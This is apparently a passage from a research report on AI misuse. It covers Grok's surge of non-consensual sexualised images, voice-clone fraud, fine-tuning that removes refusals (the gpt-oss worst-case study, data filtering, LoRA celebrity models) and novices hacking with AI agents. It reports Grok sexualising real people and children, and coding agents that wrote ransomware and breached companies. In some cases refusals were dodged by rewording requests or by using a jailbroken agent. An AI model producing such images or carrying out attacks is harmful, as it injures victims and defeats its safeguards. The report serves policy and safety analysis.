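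| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | AI-assisted classification | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million, sexualised men, women or children |

The two totals are closer than they look, because CCDH covered two more days, included men and children, and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. None of the four checked whether the person in the picture had consented, so the totals include some images that people requested of themselves. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, the user was not the author of the original post. This suggests that images of the requester were a minority, although the figure also covers people who were only asking Grok a question.

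CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated that there were more than 23,000 across the 11 days. Allowing for sampling error, but not for mistakes about age, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so a court would not necessarily find all of these images illegal. Bouchaud judged that 2% of the AI Forensics sample showed people who looked 18 or younger, most of them not sexualised. Bouchaud also found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Some of the children in the wider sample looked younger than five.

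Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined. The 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, or fewer than three each on average, so a small group of obsessive users did not produce most of them.

### The restrictions and what changed

On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users (Holyrood dates this to January 9). Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Afterwards, Grok did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

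AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the best before-and-after measurement. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in the first sample to below 10% in the second, taken on January 13 and 14. X announced its filters on January 14, so much of the fall probably came before the announcement. X may have added the filters earlier, or paying users may have asked for different things.

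These limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit images. The limits also did not remove images that were already public. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on January 15.

In February, Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). To measure how often this happened on X, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million of Grok's public conversations between February 19 and March 27. They examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image, and about 3% of these contained a sexualised image of a real person that appeared to be non-consensual. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private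 individuals.

That 3% is not comparable with January's figures of 41% to 65%, because Fontana and colleagues looked for abuse of a real person, not just revealing clothes. It may also be slightly low. The researchers could not retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those were abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with xAI's image generator, depicting women including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that some of the images and videos became unavailable after WIRED asked about them.

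### Regulators and courts

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within weeks, and France widened an existing investigation of X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Britain has moved more slowly. Its media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. On October 14 it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and it had still made no finding on them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

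The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in protections from the start.

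Several victims have gone to court. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI in July over sexualised fakes that users made of her after she criticised Musk and Grok. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. In late November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes their claim that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has yet tested these allegations. SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

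A ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people took effect on December 2 under the European Union's AI Act. It covers general image generators as well as dedicated apps. A company cannot put an AI system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against making such images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### Easy access or weak safeguards?

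In the Grok case, which is often cited as proof that easy access causes abuse, X also failed to block obviously abusive requests. Vergnolle mostly blames this failure, arguing that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

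A comparison with ChatGPT supports Vergnolle. ChatGPT is also free and easy to use, but it refused to put real people in sexualised clothing when The Star's report was written, and it did not produce a similar surge of images. The undressing sites have few safeguards, but users have to find them and then post the results elsewhere, and the sites had never produced public images on the scale seen in January. This suggests that the scale of the surge depended on both easy access and weak safeguards.

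Neither comparison isolates a single cause. ChatGPT's images appear in private chats, while on X people could see and copy each other's requests, and the site's owner was joining in. The January 8 paywall came closest to changing access alone, because it changed the price but not what the model could do. The volume dropped, as one would expect if casual users were responsible for much of it. But paying also makes a user easier to trace, and X may have been adding filters in the same week. Separating these effects would require daily counts of abusive requests, including those Grok refused, which only X has.

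The case shows more clearly that Grok's editing did not need to be better than other tools to cause the surge, and that tests of dangerous abilities would not have predicted it. xAI's later *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) notes that Grok can call an image generator on X, and reports that Grok refused almost every harmful request in chat. It includes results on biology, hacking and manipulation, but still no test of image generation or of edits to pictures of real people. Safeguards built for text may not fully carry over to images and audio.

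The words of a photo-editing request may not reveal the harm. "Put her in a swimsuit" is harmless if the user is a fashion model retouching her own portfolio. Whether the edit is abusive depends on who is in the picture, how old she is and whether she agreed, and the AI model usually lacks this information. Fontana and colleagues add that abuse often happens through a series of small edits, and recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation.

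### Cloned voices

Audio has the same problem, because a fraudster's script ("I've lost my phone, can you call me back?") may be something the real person would say. OpenAI dealt with this by limiting which voices the model could use instead of judging the words. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model's spoken conversation feature, warns that imitating a voice from a short clip could help people commit fraud or spread false information. Other risks OpenAI tied to speech included identifying strangers by their voices, guessing personal traits from how someone talks, and producing erotic or violent speech.

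OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices, which it had made with actors. It trained the model to use them, and a separate program checked the output as the model produced it and cut it off if the voice didn't match. This check was needed because, in rare cases during testing, the model had imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI reported that the program caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. But the restriction also rules out good uses, such as restoring the voice of someone who has lost it to illness.

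Other companies sell voice cloning as a product, so they have to check for consent instead. In *AI Voice Cloning: Do These 6 Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), the American non-profit Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Four of the six services, including the market leader ElevenLabs, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed, and relied on users to declare that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI did more, for example by asking for a fresh recording. The companies may have changed their checks since.

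Listeners can't be relied on to detect cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that people took a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), participants judged 58% of clones to be human, compared with 62% of real recordings.

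The second result means that participants mistook 38% of real voices for artificial ones. Telling the public to be suspicious may therefore lead them to hang up on genuine callers without catching many more fakes. The participants also knew that some of the voices were artificial. A frightened parent on a poor phone line has no such warning, so people are probably worse at detecting fakes in real frauds.

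Criminals have used cloned voices against wealthy and powerful targets. In early 2025 fraudsters imitating Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the police later froze. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Two months later it emerged that someone using an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

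### Old crimes and the volume data

None of these crimes is new. Fraudsters phoned grandparents and pretended to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed, often relying on a bad line and the victim's panic. Fake sexual images are older still. By 2023, the largest forum for deepfake pornography hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. The forum closed in 2025, but other sites remain.

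Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok. The problem is also not mainly one of large platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that one in six of the women were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, mostly on small sites that are often based offshore. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the other results were leftover search entries or pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside a politician's portrait.

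Volume data could show whether easier tools have added to total misuse or only replaced older methods. For images, Oh counted 6,700 an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 for the other five leading websites. This doesn't settle the question, because undressing sites normally deliver their images in private, and a count of new images online would miss most of their output.

Their traffic suggests a much larger business. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports an analysis that found the leading undressing sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 1.2 million a day. Nine of the ten were still reachable from the EU after the ban took effect. If one visit in six produced an image, these sites would match Grok's output in early January, when it posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Nobody has published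 the real ratio. The surge on X greatly increased the number of public images, which is a serious harm in itself, but it is impossible to say how much it raised the total.

The sceptics' case is stronger for fraud. Americans reported losing $2.3 billion to impostor scams in 2021 and $2.95 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, a rise of 28% during the years when voice cloning became cheap. Reported losses to all fraud more than doubled over the same period, from $5.8 billion to $12.5 billion. If voice cloning had transformed impersonation, losses to impostor scams would probably have grown faster than losses to other kinds of fraud.

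The anti-scam experts interviewed by Kelley and colleagues did expect AI to bring in new offenders, and these totals cannot rule that out. Most victims never report a fraud, and the statistics do not record whether a caller used a cloned voice. AI impersonation may also be counted in other categories, for example when a faked celebrity promotes an investment. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from millions of scam adverts, some of which used AI-generated impersonations of public figures. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission puts the number of times these adverts appeared in the EU in the billions, but does not estimate what share used AI.

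## Does fine-tuning add harmful ability or only remove refusals?

Fine-tuning takes more work than using a photo editor, which doesn't require the user to train a model. How much danger fine-tuning adds depends on whether it teaches the model a new ability or only stops the model from refusing to use one it already has.

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much each effect matters. If fine-tuning only removes refusals, a developer can measure how dangerous a model could become by testing a copy that never refuses. If fine-tuning also adds a lot of harmful ability, that test will underestimate the danger.

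Test scores mix the two effects, because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer:

score = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 90% of a set of dangerous questions and answers half of the rest correctly, for a score of 5%. If fine-tuning stops the refusals, the score rises to 50%, even though the model knows no more than before. If fine-tuning also raises its accuracy to 60%, the score rises to 60%, but only 10 of the 55 extra points come from new ability. To separate the effects, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned model with a copy that no longer refuses but was not trained on the subject.

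The amount of training an ability requires also helps show whether fine-tuning added it or only uncovered it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can bring back an ability that the wrapper hides. An ability that appears after a few examples was therefore probably already in the model.

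### Small add-on files

A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has made fine-tuning much cheaper. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, explain that LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small add-on instead. For a matrix W, the calculation is:

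adapted matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. B might have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Their product is a grid as large as W, but training sets only the 128,000 numbers in B and A, 0.8% as many as W contains. Using so few numbers limits the changes an add-on can make, so LoRA tends to suit a narrow change, such as a new face or drawing style, better than a whole new subject.

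The result is a small file that other people can load on top of the same original model without doing any training themselves.

### Company services and downloaded weights

When people fine-tune a model through a provider's service, as Grab did with GPT-4o, the provider can inspect their training examples. But Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes, and that standard tests often miss the damage. The provider therefore also has to monitor how people use the model after training.

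People who download a model's weights can train away its refusals cheaply and unobserved. A company's fine-tuning service may offer a more capable model to start from, but the company can monitor the training, so an attacker may have to give up either capability or privacy.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

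The researchers first made a copy of the model that almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The biology version practised specialist questions, looked for errors in laboratory procedures and learned to use a web browser better. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

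For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. For hacking, they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which refused less than 1% of the tasks.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
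| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
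| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not tested |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not tested |

On written questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. This rise is not evidence that the model learned anything, because the earlier score didn't measure what it already knew.

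Wallace and colleagues think training added some biological ability, but they attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser. A browser lets the model look up facts it hasn't learned, and users can connect one without training the model. When tested on errors in published procedures, the model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had created extra training examples to target that weakness.

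Hacking is a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning adds ability, because gpt-oss didn't refuse the hacking tasks even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score on the professional puzzles only slightly, and the change was within the margin of error. The model misjudged time limits, had trouble using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix them.

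The researchers tried other ways to improve the model's hacking, including training on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would probably attract attention on somebody else's live network.

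### How the comparison supported release

Two comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. One was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger threshold in both biology and hacking. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, it was probably below that threshold too. The other was with open-weight models that people could already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available but would not substantially advance it.

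OpenAI gave this marginal comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public. That is an odd reason to rely on it more, since a developer that can't correct a mistake would normally want a larger margin of safety, and a comparison with rivals doesn't provide one if the rivals are dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that risk could rise step by step through a series of releases. The comparison with o3 therefore matters more to the argument, because it gives some indication of how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

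OpenAI gave gpt-oss special training and a browser but did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so it underestimated what people could already do with them. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because it would make gpt-oss appear to add more than it did.

Other features of the study could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. More elaborate supporting software might have raised the scores. Attackers can keep trying new methods on the same weights for years, while OpenAI had to decide after one round of experiments.

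The researchers also acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, although some models are easier to run or fine-tune than others. They concentrated on the larger of the two gpt-oss models because it was more capable. If ease of use adds risk on its own, results for the smaller model would matter too, because it needs less equipment.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

If fine-tuning mostly exposes what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with most of the material on dangerous biology removed.

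Their filter had up to two stages. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". A small AI model could then check those documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. The two-stage filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

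O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The questions were multiple choice, and a model could get 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

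Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred. One such safeguard quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

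This is a large improvement, but each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can do that much training can probably continue for longer. They expect getting good training material to be the bigger obstacle. Their 24,453 documents came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce, including its tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

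Reducing the amount of biology in the training data may not be enough to weaken a model's ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues still found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way, when neither model refused to answer. This is plausibly because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document, and accepted that they would lose many harmless ones too.

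### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they could read the relevant summary first. A user who connects a model to a search engine, or pastes in a page from a textbook, can therefore get around much of the protection.

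Adding another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the models on the missing material and gave them the summaries.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information can also read it without a model. This is a good reply when the user only needs a fact, but a weaker one when a novice has found a technical paper and can't understand it, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

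Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not what it is willing to do. When other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to fulfill a harmful request. If they are right, filtering limits what an attacker can gain by removing refusals but does not make refusals harder to remove.

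The models in this study were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The multiple-choice tests would not show whether it could use those facts in a laboratory.

### When customisation creates the harm

An image model may be able to draw people in general but not a particular student. Someone can add the ability to draw her by fine-tuning the model on photographs of her. Tests of the original model would not reveal the danger, because her likeness comes from the photographs the user supplies.

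To measure how common such models had become, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for files their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of these files and downloaded them almost 15 million times. At least 80% of the files were LoRA add-ons.

The researchers also checked more than 15,000 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. More than 2,000 of these were designed to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

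The targets were not all famous. One person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some creators used about 200 pictures of their subject, but many reported needing only 20. According to one online tutorial, training could take as little as 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some gaming computers have.

These figures do not measure how many abusive images people made. Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models, for ethical reasons, and a fan might use one to make an ordinary portrait. But creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and some wrote in the description that their model tended to produce explicit images. The study also did not cover anything people shared privately, and each downloaded model could produce an unlimited number of images.

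Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so creators could share such a model if they advertised it with innocent pictures. Hugging Face banned models of people who had not consented, but the researchers still found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, which suggests that a hosting site can keep out at least some harmful models when it tries.

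Only 2,804 people had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, and one of them had uploaded 975. On average, each uploader's models had about 5,300 downloads, so most users were using fine-tuned models without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

### Which 2026 models faced the same test

Developers still differ on whether to test a fine-tuned version of a model before publishing its weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines explains that it tested fine-tuned variants of Inkling and Inkling Small before release because refusals are not a lasting safeguard for open weights.

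Thinking Machines also hired outside testers, including the research organisation FAR.AI for weapons and hacking. The company reports that the testers did not find abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The finding on abilities is more useful for judging misuse, because a determined user can remove the safeguards.

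In November 2026 another company, Reflection, released the open-weight model Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes extensive safety testing but no test of a version fine-tuned for misuse. This gap matters because Reflection intends others to fine-tune Beam and worked with partners to support this.

Some of Reflection's tests still give a good idea of what such a version would know. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, where 31% would beat the median expert. Its score was the highest of the 13 open-weight models tested, although four others were within about a point. On virology questions without pictures, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%.

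On another set of advanced biology questions, Reflection measured refusals separately. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions and scored 37.9% overall, or 39.8% on those it answered. Removing its refusals would therefore raise its score by only about two points, unless Beam is especially good at the questions it refused.

Fine-tuning away refusals would matter more for openly dangerous requests. Reflection tested models on 398 biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, and Beam refused 64.6% of them. Only one other model refused more, and ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer. Removing refusals from those ten would often be unnecessary, because they already answered most of the requests.

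Reflection also asked 20 people without scientific backgrounds to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours. Under scoring designed by experts, Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6. But nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

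The trial was too small to show much, and even a larger one with the same design wouldn't show whether people using Beam did badly because it knew too little or because it refused to help. The difference matters because fine-tuning could remove the refusals. A third group, using a copy of Beam without refusals, would have shown how much of Beam's apparent safety would remain after such fine-tuning.

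Reflection also commissioned attacks on Beam from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get Beam to help. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most scenarios in the other areas. These results measure how well Beam's refusals hold up against prompts, which is irrelevant to someone who removes the refusals by fine-tuning.

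In Reflection's hacking tests, Beam solved 9 of 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. In separate tests, the security company Irregular found that Beam could not complete any realistic attack from start to finish. Irregular limited its reassuring conclusion to the model "in its tested form". Reflection thinks better supporting software could raise the scores substantially, so here too an attacker might gain more from better tools than from further training.

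Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry and hacking, largely because other open-weight models have similar abilities. Fine-tuning Beam might not change that rating, since people can fine-tune the other models too. But Reflection did not test a fine-tuned version, so it cannot say how dangerous Beam could become, only that the released version seems to add little risk beyond that of other models.

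### When customisation adds ability

Fine-tuning adds the most ability when a model lacks a narrow skill or piece of knowledge that the training examples can supply. Twenty photographs contain most of what an image model needs to draw a particular face. GPT-4o learned from Automat's screenshots to find the right button on a screen. Training on hacking puzzles helped gpt-oss much less, because the model mainly lacked the general skill of managing a long task.

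The person fine-tuning the model also has to be able to get the examples. Anyone can collect photographs of a classmate and see at once whether the result looks like her. In biology, both collecting examples and checking results are harder. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Someone with that expertise needs the model's help less, and may still have to do an experiment to find out whether its advice works.

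Add-on files could weaken this protection. If one expert built and shared a useful add-on for a dangerous task, novices could use it without understanding how it worked, as millions of downloads of celebrity models show. Neither OpenAI's study nor *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a file would be easy to make for biology, but both used models from 2025 and fairly small amounts of specialist data.

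For now, developers can get a reasonable first estimate of how much an open-weight language model could help an attacker in biology or hacking by testing a copy that has good tools and no refusals. Developers of image models would learn much less from this, and need to test what their model can do after someone fine-tunes it on a real person's face.

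## Have cheap, simple tools made unskilled people effective attackers?

Hackers were passing ready-made tools to beginners long before people shared celebrity add-ons for image models. People who run other hackers' programs without understanding them have long been called "script kiddies". Cybercrime is a good place to look for evidence of whether cheap, simple AI tools have turned such people into serious attackers, because it leaves more public records than most misuse. Victims report break-ins, AI companies log what users type, and careless criminals leave their files on servers that anyone can open.

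### The skills an attack requires

To profit from a company's data, an attacker has to find a weakness, get into the network, work out what is on it, take something valuable and turn it into money without getting caught. Few people are good at all of this, which is one reason criminals specialise and sell services to each other.

Script kiddies, unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools, could skip some of the learning, but only if a more skilled programmer had written the code they needed. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that this was true even for publicly known flaws. If the code failed because the victim's system was slightly unusual, these attackers were usually stuck.

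A chatbot can write code and explain an error message, but the user still has to run the code, notice what went wrong and describe it. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and tries something else if a command fails, so the user may never see the error. For someone who can't program, this could help more than a modest improvement in the underlying model.

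Other skills are harder to hand over to an agent. Offenders still have to judge whether the agent's work is good, hide their identity and collect the money. The recorded cases suggest that many do these things badly.

### What unskilled offenders have managed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay.) Packages cost $400 to $1,200. The seller used Claude, then one of the most capable models available, and did not seem able to write the encryption or fix faults without it. Anthropic considered the ransomware capable, and its features included ways to avoid security software. The case shows that someone with little skill could make and market ransomware, but not how much damage the product did, because Anthropic gives no number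 of buyers or victims.

The same report has a clearer example of AI replacing training, though it involves employment fraud rather than hacking. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for its weapons programmes. It used to train them for years at elite universities. Anthropic found operators who held engineering jobs but apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like the work of people who were already employed.

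AWS, Amazon's cloud business, investigated a larger hacking campaign. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker didn't need a software flaw, because the firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. The attacker used AI services from at least two companies to plan the attacks and write the tools. AWS doesn't name the models, but guessing weak passwords shouldn't require a frontier model.

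AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The AI produced accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan, and couldn't work out why an attempt had failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against up-to-date software, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually responded by moving on to another target. Even so, the attacker stole complete password databases from several organisations and went after backup servers, which criminals often do before using ransomware.

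In June 2026 the security researchers OALABS published an unusually detailed record of a beginner's attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), they recovered over 1,000 sessions in which one man used Claude and Codex, mainly Claude. He gave vague orders and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the code and collect the data. He was partly running copies of Claude Code he had stolen from other people, so account checks and prices were not much of a barrier. The agents objected on policy grounds only ten times, and he got past most of the objections by rewording his requests.

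He broke into at least 14 companies, but the logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He also asked Claude to improve his CV, which included his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

An even less skilled offender appeared in November. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026) summarises the security company SOCRadar's investigation of a French speaker whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. In nine days he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent called Hermes that no longer refused requests. The agent attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and stole an insurer's customer database and files from 13 town halls. We can't tell from the agent's name how capable its underlying model was.

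BabidiGhost sometimes could not find the files his agent had produced. SOCRadar discovered his activity because he left his server open to the internet. A second server showed a much larger operation. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) puts the total at 1,093 systems taken over in four weeks, all running Metabase, a program that companies use to display their data.

The insurer's copy of Metabase had a flaw that became public in 2023, and free code for exploiting it was already available in 38 places on GitHub. An unskilled attacker could therefore have got in without AI. The agent did the work before and after that step, including finding targets, adapting the code and copying out the data. The crime still took effort, as BabidiGhost was giving the agent about 200 orders a day.

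### When a sophisticated attack says little about the attacker

Several larger attacks in late 2026 are weaker evidence about what beginners can do. In October, a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $5,000, or at most $50 a site. The quote about the campaign in the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) would once have implied a skilled attacker, but it is weaker evidence of skill now because agents did much of the work.

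Two cases from November also leave the attackers' skill unclear. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found an AI system that had built and run an attack in under six hours and stolen thousands of logins. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes the theft of 737,793 card records from three payment processors. Little human involvement could mean that a beginner left everything to the agent, or that an expert had set it up well.

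Anthropic's most famous case also doesn't show that the attacker was unskilled. In 2025 someone used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. The attacker had given Claude a detailed file of preferred methods, and Anthropic never says that he or she lacked skill, although security researchers' name for this approach, "vibe hacking", suggests an amateur. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said one person can now do what used to take a team of sophisticated attackers. If so, the campaign is better evidence that AI increases the output of capable criminals than that it creates new ones.

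### Experienced offenders get more from the same tools

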